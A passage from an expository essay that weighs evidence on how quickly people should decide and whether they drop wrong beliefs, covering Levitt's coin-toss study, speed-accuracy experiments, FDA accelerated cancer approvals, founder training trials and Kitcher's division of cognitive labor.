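*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website that the economist Steven Levitt opened in January 2013 for people who were stuck on a decision. He found most participants through the podcast, blog and other social media of *Freakonomics*, the popular book he co-wrote. Visitors picked a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and said how happy they were and how likely they were to make the change. The website then tossed a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least that long. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, along with a friend or relative if they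 had named one.

He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. After two months, about 63% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% he would expect if they had ignored it. For decisions that outside raters considered important, the figure was about 56%.

People who let a coin decide are presumably close to indifferent. According to expected-utility theory, those who change should then end up about as happy, on average, as those who don't. Levitt found that those who changed were happier, but people with better prospects may have been more likely to change. He therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, because only chance separated the two groups.

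For important decisions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months, and 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the whole difference came from the extra 11% who made the change, who must have gained an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.11, or roughly 2.2 points. The table gives the results for both kinds of decision, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

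| Decision and survey | Extra chance of changing after heads (percentage points) | How much happier changers were | Estimated effect of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important, two months | 11 | 0.8 | 0.6 (−0.4 to 1.5) |
| Important, six months | 11 | 1.0 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |
| Less important, two months | 36 | 0.2 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.2) |
| Less important, six months | 30 | 0.2 | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |

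There was a clear gain only for important decisions, and only after six months. In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends that people who can't decide choose the change, but in the article he calls his results "merely suggestive".

### How much the coin can tell us

The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and they were willing to use a coin toss to help make decisions about their marriages. They may have been unusually bad at making changes. Levitt replies that if this were true, those who made a change should already have been much happier after two months. But someone who has just left a job or a partner may need longer than that to feel the benefit.

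Many people also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, although 3,655 people never got the second survey because the study ended first. Using the friends' answers, he found that 75% of those who had followed the coin on an important decision completed their own six-month survey, compared with 68% of those who had not. He estimates that this difference accounts for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.

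His conclusion would be in more doubt if happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails were especially likely to reply. He found no sign of this, but at six months he had reports from fewer than 500 friends, too few to rule out a bias of ten percentage points.

The friends also helped him check whether people exaggerated their happiness to justify what they had done. Friends thought the changers were happier by about as much as the changers themselves reported. That supports the simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't. There were too few friends to check the estimate based on the coin.

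That estimate is fragile because Levitt divides by the coin's effect on whether people made a change, which was only 0.11. Suppose getting tails disappointed people by 0.1 points, whatever they then did. Dividing by 0.11 would turn this into an apparent gain of 0.9 from changing. The problem is most obvious for people who were thinking of moving house. The coin had almost no effect on whether they had moved after two months, so the same formula gives an estimated gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale, with a standard error of 450.

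Levitt's results give fairly good reason to think that people like his participants undervalue change, but the 2.2-point figure is probably too uncertain to rely on. He also counted only the happiness of the person who tossed the coin, and a partner who was left because of the toss might have answered differently.

The experiment provides less evidence about how quickly people should decide. A person who followed the coin could stop deliberating whether it landed on leaving or staying, and Levitt had no comparison group asked to keep thinking. Someone who thought for another month and realised that she had been undervaluing change would gain almost as much as someone who left at once.

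Still, a person deciding whether to leave a job is usually still in it, so if leaving would be better, she loses something each month she delays. Some evidence suggests that Levitt's participants were slow in this way. They had made fewer changes than they predicted after two months, but had caught up after six. Across all decisions, the coin's effect on whether people changed fell from 25 to 21 percentage points between the surveys, so the coin had partly brought changes forward. The effect did not fall for important decisions.

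### The pace that earns most

Psychologists can measure speed more directly by giving people many small decisions and calculating how long they should spend on each. Suppose a player earns a point for each right answer. She waits one second between questions, or two if she was wrong. If she takes 0.8 seconds to answer and is right 80% of the time, each question takes two seconds on average, including the wait, and she earns 24 points a minute. If she takes 1.6 seconds and is right 90% of the time, she earns 20. If she guesses after 0.3 seconds and is right half the time, she earns about 17.

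*People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 341 students. The students watched a cloud of 40 dots, four of them moving together, and judged whether the cloud was drifting to the top left or top right. Every group worked at a more cautious pace than the one that would have earned the most points per minute, including the groups the researchers had told to aim for that. All the groups moved closer to the best-earning pace with practice.

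Taylor and colleagues left out 91 other students who got fewer than 60% of their answers right; guessing would get about 50%. Some may have misunderstood the task, but others may have been rushing. Leaving them out could make students look more cautious than they are.

Whether people seem too cautious also depends on the task. In the third experiment, the researchers removed the extra wait after a mistake, which made it best to answer faster, and the students ended up further from the best pace. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, reported in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, in which the waits after errors were longer and people's usual pace was about right. People may have a habitual level of caution that they are reluctant to change, and it suits some tasks better than others.

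People balance speed and accuracy well in some tasks. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, paid people to touch a small target on a screen. The target's value fell to zero within a second or less, so they had to balance accuracy against speed. After a training session, 13 of the 16 chose a speed that the researchers could not distinguish from the best one. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, also found that people came close to the highest possible reward rate when they had to combine information from several senses.

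Beginners seem to be the most cautious. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2011) trained people extensively and found that they favoured accuracy too much at first, but much less later. They attribute the remaining bias to people's uncertainty about how much time was passing. Taylor and colleagues warn that people may also speed up with practice because they are tired or bored.

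A beginner's caution may even be sensible. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* describes rats that, while learning a task, responded more slowly than was best for immediate reward. A slower rat earned less at first but learned faster, and could earn more in total. If people learn the same way, an experimenter who measures only their first hour will mistake some of the slowness that helps them learn for excessive caution.

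They may also care about being right for its own sake. *Of monkeys and men* suggests that people maximise some combination of reward rate and accuracy. In James's terms, they give more weight to avoiding error than the experimenter's scoring system does, and it is hard to call that a mistake when they lose only a few points.

Decisions in the moving-dot experiments take about a second each, and people make hundreds of them with constant feedback. Hardly anyone gets that much practice at choosing a career. If beginners tend to be too cautious, people might be too cautious about large decisions as well, but we can't infer that from these experiments.

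### Buying information and ending a search

In other experiments, people choose how much evidence to collect before they answer. For example, a participant might draw beads from a jar, one at a time, until she is ready to say which of two colours is more common. Attaallah, Petitet and Husain (2025) review this research in *Active information sampling in health and disease* and find that people often buy too much evidence when they have to pay for each piece, especially if the price is high, but more often stop too early when evidence is cheap or free.

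People would make both mistakes if they gave too little weight to the price. Suppose a participant should draw 4 beads when they are expensive and 20 when they are free. If she always draws 10, she will seem too slow when beads are expensive and too hasty when they are free. This would also fit the results with the moving dots, where people did not speed up enough when the best pace became faster. But it can't explain why the players in Krueger and colleagues' gambling game generally gathered too little information even though they had to pay for it.

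Stopping early isn't always a mistake, either. Attaallah and colleagues point out that a participant may be bored or tired, or may earn more by moving on to the next question, as in the earlier argument for deciding from a single sample. Such a person will look impatient if the experimenter counts only the price of the beads. People also differ, so an average doesn't show whether a particular person should slow down. Patients with delusions drew fewer beads before deciding than healthy people did, and so did healthy people prone to delusional thinking.

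Searching for a flat or a job is different because each offer may disappear while the person looks for a better one. In *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* (van de Wouw, McKay and Furl, 2024), people chose a phone contract from a series of real prices, typically twelve. They saw one price at a time and could not go back to one they had rejected. In one version they earned 12p for picking the cheapest, 8p for the second cheapest, 4p for the third and nothing for any other.

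Van de Wouw and colleagues compared people with a computer program that worked out the best time to stop searching, and people often stopped sooner. When the researchers changed the length of the series or the payments to favor longer searches, people searched for longer, but not by enough, so they fell even further short. Some other recent studies have found that people search for too long, so the researchers do not claim that everyone stops too early.

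They think that many people stopped early because they were too pessimistic about the prices still to come. Suppose a shopper has one more price to see, and prices average £900. If she thinks they average £1,000, she will accept an offer of £950 and pay £50 more than she could expect to pay by waiting. She needs to know what other contracts cost, so telling her to think harder about the offer in front of her would not help.

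Pessimism of this kind might also explain Levitt's results. Someone who underestimates the jobs she hasn't seen will accept the first decent offer too quickly when she is unemployed, and then stay in that job too long. This is only a guess, but if it is right, finding out about other jobs would help her more than a general rule about how long to deliberate.

### When thoroughness stops the work

The participants in these experiments knew what question they had to answer, but people who investigate a large subject often have to work out the question as they go. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Holden Karnofsky calls a problem wicked if it is vaguely defined and has no clear endpoint. His example comes from 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld were starting GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors.

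Karnofsky and his colleagues had already chosen their top charity, and he only had to explain the choice on their website. He wanted to say that their top charities were the ones that had demonstrated their impact. To be sure, he decided to check the websites of 48 charities that had not taken part in their review. He got through six in the first hour and expected the full list to take eight. Then he found a charity that cited research on wells, and he began to read the research. Two weeks later he had checked only about a third of the list. He gave himself one more week to finish, but reached only 60%. He later decided that he could have avoided most of this work by rewording the claim.

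Karnofsky's companion essay, *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, recommends some laziness and impatience to people who get stuck like this. By impatience he means interrupting yourself often to ask why the current task matters to the larger goal, and how long the project will take if you do the rest just as thoroughly. In the early days of GiveWell, he would ask whether a colleague wanted to spend another 100 hours on a question, or write down their best guess in a few sentences and list the question for later. Karnofsky thinks he and Hassenfeld ended up about three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as Karnofsky wanted.

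This is informal value-of-information reasoning, and it is good advice for someone who has forgotten what the next week's reading is for. But it is weak evidence that people deliberate too long. Karnofsky is recalling his own experience many years later, and says his account of 2007 is probably not literally accurate. Nobody can compare the GiveWell he built with one whose founders finished checking the list, either.

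He says that GiveWell's first published research "was actually pretty bad", and that the version that began to satisfy donors a few years later recommended entirely different charities. He concludes that early work only needs to move the discussion forward. That is reasonable if readers treat the work as provisional. But some donors may have followed the first recommendations, and their money would have done more good if he had found the better charities sooner. It is unclear whether more checking in 2007 would have found them.

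Karnofsky addresses his advice to conscientious people who set themselves impossible standards. He thinks most people who look into important questions write down what they already believe, add some evidence they haven't examined carefully and publish it, and he says he would emphasise quite different things if he were writing for the average person. The laboratory results are compatible with this, since some people stopped too soon and others went on too long. But nobody in those experiments had to decide what the question was, so the results cannot confirm that thoroughness does the damage he describes.

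### Testing speed on large decisions

Researchers could test whether people take too long over large decisions by adapting Levitt's method so that chance determines when people decide, not what they choose. For example, they could recruit people who are stuck on whether to change jobs, then ask a random half to decide within a week and the other half to decide after three months. They would then compare the two groups, including people who missed their deadlines, because those who keep to a deadline may differ from those who don't.

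Researchers would need to ask participants how they were every month, so that three unhappy months of waiting counted against the slower group. They should continue for several years, since some changes take that long to turn out well or badly. They could also use pay and employment records to find out what happened to people who stopped answering surveys. They could ask the families affected by the decision as well.

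The study would have to be large. In Levitt's data, happiness scores had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between the groups, researchers would need final surveys from about 2,500 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for initial happiness. Levitt's estimate for important decisions at six months was based on 2,874 people in total.

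It would be wrong to set random deadlines for some irreversible choices, such as whether to have a child. But employers and universities already set deadlines for accepting offers. They could vary these at random, giving some applicants a week and others a month, and ask both groups five years later whether they are glad of their choice.

Researchers should also ask all participants at the start what they expect to learn by waiting, and check later whether they learned it. The researchers could then see whether the slower group did better only when its members learned something useful during the three months.

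## Whether people give up provisional beliefs that turn out wrong

A person who acts early on an uncertain idea will often be wrong, which is acceptable only if she finds out and changes course. Descartes, Peirce and Popper all counted on people doing so. Psychologists have studied whether people do give up beliefs that turn out wrong, sometimes by giving them evidence for a belief and then withdrawing that evidence.

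### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In 1975 the American psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to read pairs of suicide notes and pick out the genuine one in each pair. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10. The researchers later admitted that they had assigned the scores at random before the students began, and then asked the students how many they thought they had really got right. Those who had heard the high score still gave higher estimates than those who had heard the low one.

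Psychologists call this belief perseverance. One explanation is that people look for reasons when they hear a surprising result, and still believe those reasons after learning the result was false. A student with a high score might remember that her friends confide in her. That memory is real, but she thought of it only because of the score. With a low score, she might have remembered the time she badly misjudged her flatmate. To return to her original view of herself, she has to discount the memory as well as the score, which few people think to do.

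Later work supports this explanation. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross had students read about two firefighters, one good at the job and one bad. Some students read that the good firefighter liked taking risks, and others read that he was cautious. The students then learned that both cases were invented, but many still believed the link between risk-taking and firefighting that they had read about. The belief lasted better among students who had written an explanation of it.

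In the 1975 research, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers admitted that the scores were fake and also explained how a false impression can survive.

These beliefs were only minutes old, and the students had nothing invested in them. A founder who has spent a year on her product may find it harder to give up her beliefs about it, as Clifford would expect. But the students also lost nothing by being wrong, and they had just discovered that the experimenter was willing to lie to them, which gave them some reason to doubt what he said next.

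In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a news report about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining the thick smoke. They did this less often if the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

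Researchers disagree about how large this lasting influence usually is. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples and found that people who had received a correction still differed from people who had never seen the false claim by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, a large difference. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two reviews covered different experiments, so the effect's size probably depends heavily on the claim and the correction.

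People usually move towards the truth when somebody corrects them, even if they don't move all the way. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2021, and found that they reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

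Often nobody tells people that their provisional beliefs are wrong. Mark Twain described a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold lids as well as hot ones. Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect after this cat in 2001. They used simulations to show that people who repeat what has worked and avoid what has failed become biased against risky or new options.

Suppose a diner's usual restaurant serves her a good meal half the time. A new restaurant does so 60% of the time, but she doesn't know this. She tries it, and goes back as long as at least half her meals there have been good. The first meal has a 40% chance of being bad, in which case she never returns. If it is good, a later run of bad meals may still put her off. Over an unlimited number of visits, the chance that she eventually gives up on the better restaurant is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds.

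Now suppose the new restaurant is worse than her usual one and serves a good meal only 40% of the time. She is certain to give up on it eventually, after five visits on average. She goes back to a restaurant she overrates and discovers her mistake, but she stays away from one she underrates and so gets no more evidence about it. Her beliefs about the places she avoids will therefore be too pessimistic on the whole, even though she reasons sensibly from every meal she eats.

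If she commits to ten meals at the better restaurant before she starts judging it, her chance of wrongly abandoning it falls from 67% to about 41%, which is still high.

Russell Fazio and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2004 experiment in which people played a game with beans. Some kinds of bean gained points and others lost them, and at first people could find out which only by choosing a bean. They learned the bad beans better than the good ones, because they kept avoiding good beans they had mistaken for bad. When the researchers showed them the value of every bean, including those they had turned down, the difference went away.

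People can also fall into a learning trap by paying attention to too few features. Psychologists use the term for a false belief that lasts through plenty of experience, and Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied this kind of trap in 2018. Suppose a beekeeper doesn't know that bees are dangerous only if they have both stripes and long wings. After a few stings, she decides to avoid every striped bee. She is never stung again, but if the four combinations of stripes and wing length are equally common, she is also avoiding a third of the harmless bees. She will never learn this because she never goes near them.

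Rich and Gureckis gave people choices in which they could learn the truth about something only by approaching it. Many settled on a rule that was too simple and kept it. The researchers then tried several changes that should have helped, but people still settled on overly simple rules and kept them.

So the belief that something is not worth trying needs more deliberate checking than the belief that it is. The angler who used Thompson sampling did this automatically, because she sometimes went back to the lake she thought was worse. Other people can ask friends who have been there more recently, or set a date to try again. None of this is worth doing if another try could be disastrous.

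### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

A regulator can have the same problem. If it rejects a good drug on weak evidence, few patients will take the drug and the mistake may never be discovered. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to avoid this with a programme called accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease because of an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

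The early evidence is often limited. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined 133 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA had later confirmed or withdrawn, in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. The trials supporting these approvals had a median of 130 patients, and 68% had no comparison group.

In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years for a confirmatory trial. According to the American Association for Cancer Research, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that 41% had shown no such benefit and 15% had no result yet.

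The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 63% of the 46 and withdrawn only 22%. About 29 drugs therefore had full approval, but only 20 had a demonstrated benefit, so at least nine were fully approved without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In many such cases the FDA had accepted another indirect measure, such as how long a tumour took to grow. Slowing a tumour may still do some good, so it would be wrong to call all nine drugs failures, but the confirmatory trials in those cases did not establish whether patients lived longer or better. OncLive, a cancer news site, adds that Liu and colleagues relied on published survival and quality-of-life data, which could make the drugs look better than they are.

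Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found a similar gap over a longer period. Of 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had made permanent by August 2024, only 34 rested on a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Those 34 took a median of 2.15 years to confirm, and the others took a median of 3.70 years. Favorable survival results seem to come sooner, so a patient might treat a long wait for results as a mild warning about a drug.

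### How long the withdrawals took

The FDA used to be very slow to withdraw cancer approvals. The agency's list, *Withdrawn*, has six withdrawals from 2011 to 2013, and four of those approvals had lasted more than eight years. It has none for the next six years, then 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports Liu and colleagues' finding that between 2013 and 2023 the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

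*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 American conditional approvals based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, the FDA had made 71 of them permanent and withdrawn 23. The other 67 were still undecided, though some of those were recent.

For the lung cancer drug Zepzelca, getting the evidence took much longer than acting on it. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in June 2020 for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown after chemotherapy. In the confirmatory trial of 724 patients, median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with older chemotherapy, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The manufacturer announced this result on 12 June 2026, six years after the approval,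 and the FDA withdrew the approval less than four months later, on 30 September. Serious side effects from treatment were less common with Zepzelca alone (35% of patients) than with chemotherapy (64%), and the FDA still approves the drug for another use.

OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) describes another withdrawal that September, for a colorectal cancer treatment that had also failed its confirmatory trial.

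The delay tends to be shorter if the confirmatory trial has already begun when the drug is approved. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually withdrew, Tibau and colleagues found a median time to withdrawal of 3.81 years when a trial was running at approval, and 7.31 years when it wasn't. If 1,000 new patients a year took such a drug, the longer delay would put about 3,500 more people on a treatment without a proven benefit. The comparison doesn't prove that early trials cause early withdrawals, since companies may start trials sooner for some kinds of drug than others, but a trial that starts later will usually finish later.

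Approval can also make the trial harder to run, because patients who can get the new drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them the old one.

### Whether the early approvals were worth it

Patients gained from some of these drugs, and they would have lost years by waiting. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older adults, who took cancer drugs under 90 accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 17% took a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew, and 45% took one that was shown to lengthen life.

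Their model gives a total gain of 76,164 years of life by 2022, or about five months per patient. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, account for 68% of that gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

A programme can therefore be worthwhile even if most of its early bets fail, provided a few do very well. But that doesn't justify keeping the failures. The patients who gained years of life from the melanoma drug would have gained just as many if the FDA had withdrawn the useless drugs sooner.

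Congress changed the rules in December 2022. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had not enrolled a single patient in a confirmatory trial more than a year after approval. The FDA can now require the trial to be underway before it approves the drug or within a set period afterwards, and can set conditions such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. If they don't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

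It is too early to know how well this works. The FDA set out what counts as underway in a draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, and its broader guidance on accelerated approval was also still a draft in May 2026 (Clinical Leader, 2026). In September 2026, Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many studies the FDA had ordered after approving drugs and medical devices were behind schedule or overdue.

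### Keeping several hypotheses at once

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin thought people could protect themselves earlier, before they became attached to an idea. In an 1890 essay in *Science*, he described how an investigator who thinks of an explanation comes to feel something like a parent's affection for it. The investigator looks for facts that fit and passes over those that don't, until the tentative idea becomes what Chamberlin called a ruling theory. Treating the idea as a working hypothesis is better, but Chamberlin thought a single working hypothesis could easily turn into a ruling theory too.

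Chamberlin's remedy was to think of every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them all. An investigator who does this is less likely to have a favourite, or to stop at the first cause when there are several. Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust might all have helped to form.

Keeping a rival hypothesis in mind also helps people notice when evidence doesn't favor their belief. Suppose a gardener thinks her plants are drooping because they need water. If 80% of dry plants droop and 80% of overwatered plants do too, drooping leaves can't help her tell which problem she has. They may still seem to confirm her idea if dryness is the only explanation she considers, and she will water the plants. If she also considers overwatering, she will feel the soil first.

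Experiments give this some support. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to assess studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. People usually judge a study more kindly when it agrees with them. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to change this. Telling them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite helped much more.

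Whether a formal procedure helps professionals is less clear. Some intelligence agencies teach a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists the possible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom used the method. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent. The analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps.

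Chamberlin admitted that his method could make people hesitate when they needed to act. But a person can act on one hypothesis while keeping a list of the others, and a researcher can do the same while endorsing a theory for years. The list is useful mainly when something goes wrong, because she then has other hypotheses to try. In the warehouse experiment, people more readily stopped blaming the paint and gas for the fire once they had another explanation.

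### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues have run the best trials of whether people can learn to treat their own plans as hypotheses. The first, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), gave ten training sessions to the founders of 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total.

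Every founder learned the same business tools, including how to interview customers and run surveys. Randomly chosen founders also learned to use those tools like scientists, which meant saying why they expected their business to work, deriving predictions that could fail, testing them and revising their beliefs. One founder who sold electronics in London had a theory that customers didn't care about technical details and only wanted their problem solved. He tested it by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. These sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way, and soon made up a third of his business.

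The table shows the effects of the scientific training. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Outcome | First trial (116 firms) | All four trials (759 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of abandoning the project | +3.5 percentage points (p = 0.65) | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) |
| Number of major changes of course | +0.26 (p = 0.02) | −0.05 (p = 0.49) |
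| Chance of changing course exactly once | – | +8.3 points (p = 0.003) |
| Chance of changing course more than twice | – | −3.7 points (p = 0.001) |
| Revenue | +€10,799 (p = 0.13) | +€6,999 (p = 0.03) |

The first trial suggested that trained founders made more major changes of course, defined as offering customers something substantially different or selling to different customers. The combined trials didn't confirm this. Instead, trained founders were more likely to change once and less likely to keep changing.

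The best-supported result is that the course made firms more likely to abandon their projects. All three newer trials found this, with estimated increases of 9.6 to 15.8 percentage points. Since 34% of all the firms gave up during the study, an extra 10 points is a large effect for a short course.

We can't tell whether the founders abandoned the right projects, because nobody knows what the abandoned businesses would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training made founders search more efficiently and also made them more doubtful, so an idea had to look better before they would commit to it. More doubtful founders will drop more good ideas as well as more bad ones.

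The revenue results are only slightly reassuring on this point. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly affect the average. The p-value implies a plausible range of about €700 to €13,300 for the true gain. The researchers followed the firms for at most 16 months, and for only nine months in London, which is too short to know which ideas would eventually have succeeded.

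A founder can also misread her tests. Zellweger and Zenger, in *Entrepreneurs as Scientists*, point out that a good idea may fail a test and a bad one may pass, and that a founder may change too much or too little in response. A café owner shouldn't conclude from one empty, rainy week that nobody likes her coffee, but she also shouldn't keep blaming the weather if the café is empty for six months.

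### Deciding in advance when to stop

One way to avoid endless excuses is to write down beforehand what result would change your mind. Suppose a founder shows her product to 20 people. Each has a 30% chance of ordering it if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. She decides to drop it unless at least four people order. She then has about an 11% chance of dropping a good product and a 13% chance of keeping a bad one.

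If she hasn't written anything down and only three people order, she might decide that she asked the wrong sort of people and try 20 others. If she always allows herself one more try, her chance of keeping a bad product rises to 25%. With two more tries, it rises to 35%. Each excuse may sound reasonable when she makes it. Extra tries also make her less likely to drop a good product, so she could reasonably plan for two rounds from the start. But she should then require a better result to have the same protection against a bad product.

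Some experimental evidence suggests that such rules help. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students make investment decisions for a company and then told them that the product they had backed was doing badly. People in this position often put in more money. The students put in less if they had first set minimum targets for the product, with a change of policy if it missed them.

In 2007 Marlone Henderson, Peter Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen tested plans such as "if I receive disappointing feedback, then I'll switch my strategy". People who made this plan were more likely to abandon a failing strategy than people who only had the goal of doing well. People who planned instead to stop and think about how things were going also considered whether their results had recently improved. Planning to stop and think may be better for someone who can't predict exactly how her project might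 fail.

Medical researchers have tried something similar on a much larger scale by registering in advance which result would count as success. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became common, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, and the newer treatments may have been compared with better care. But a drop that large suggests researchers had sometimes chosen their measure of success after seeing the results.

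There is fairly good evidence that committing in advance can change what people do in the laboratory, and registration has probably made trials more honest. The evidence is much weaker for individuals who write down what would change their minds about their careers or companies. The founders in Camuffo's trials learned to state predictions that could fail, but they learned several other things at the same time, so the trials can't isolate the effect of that habit.

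Setting a stopping rule takes only a few minutes, and the main danger is choosing a bad one. A founder who promises to quit if she has fewer than 100 customers by June may give up just as things are improving, or carry on until June even though she knows by March that the product is unsafe. She can guard against the first mistake by asking someone with no stake in the company to approve any extension, and against the second by treating June as the latest date for stopping rather than the only one.

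## Whether groups gain when members hold on to unproven ideas

If every researcher in a field applied the same sensible stopping rule to the same evidence, they would all give up an idea on the same day. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines this happening to the chemists of 1787. Just before noon on 23 April, the evidence slightly favours the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. At noon, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier shifts the balance of evidence to 0.51 for his new chemistry and 0.49 for phlogiston, and every rational chemist switches to the new chemistry.

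Each chemist has responded correctly to the evidence. But anyone running the field would want some of them to stay with phlogiston a while longer, since it is still almost as likely to be right as its rival. A choice that looks unreasonable in one person may be good for the group.

### Dividing researchers between two theories

Suppose exactly one of two theories is true. Theory A has a probability of 0.8 and theory B 0.2. If n researchers work on the true theory, the chance that they establish it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one researcher has a 0.5 chance, two have 0.75 and three have 0.875. Nobody can establish the false theory. The table shows how well four researchers would do.

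| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of finding the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.19 |

The fourth researcher adds 0.05 by joining the other three on A, but 0.10 by working alone on B. She should choose B even though it is probably false. With four researchers, this holds as long as the probability that B is true is above one ninth.

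She has no reason to believe B, though, and her credence in it should stay at 0.2. Kitcher thinks this distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it doesn't by itself remove the conflict between the individual and the group, because a person working alone who wanted the truth would pursue the likelier theory too. Pursuing B makes sense only because other people are already working on A. Fleisher used the same argument to defend endorsing an unlikely theory.

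### Prizes and crowds

Even selfish researchers can spread out across theories in Kitcher's model. He supposes that they only want a prize, and that everyone working on the successful theory has an equal chance of winning it. If eight researchers all work on theory A, each has a chance of just under 0.10. One who moves to theory B has a chance of exactly 0.10, so she gains slightly, and the field's chance of success rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Nobody else gains by following her, although the field's chance would be highest, at 0.95, with three people on B.

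With only four researchers, the prize doesn't help. Each has a 0.19 chance of winning it by staying on A but only a 0.10 chance by switching to B, so they all stay.

Kitcher also points out that one researcher may achieve almost nothing on a theory that needs a large team. In that case it helps if the head of a laboratory can move everyone in it to the neglected theory at once.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, applied this reasoning to the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he argues that the rule is especially good at spreading researchers efficiently across projects. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he examines how it can fail to do this.

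Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the argument assumes published findings will hold up when someone repeats the work. In the example above, everyone can recognise the true theory once somebody has established it. If many findings are wrong, a field also needs people to check them, and the priority rule gives those people little or no credit. Scientists also get much of their credit through citations, and Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero suggest in *Academic Bubbles* (2026) that this may draw too many of them into established fields.

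### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

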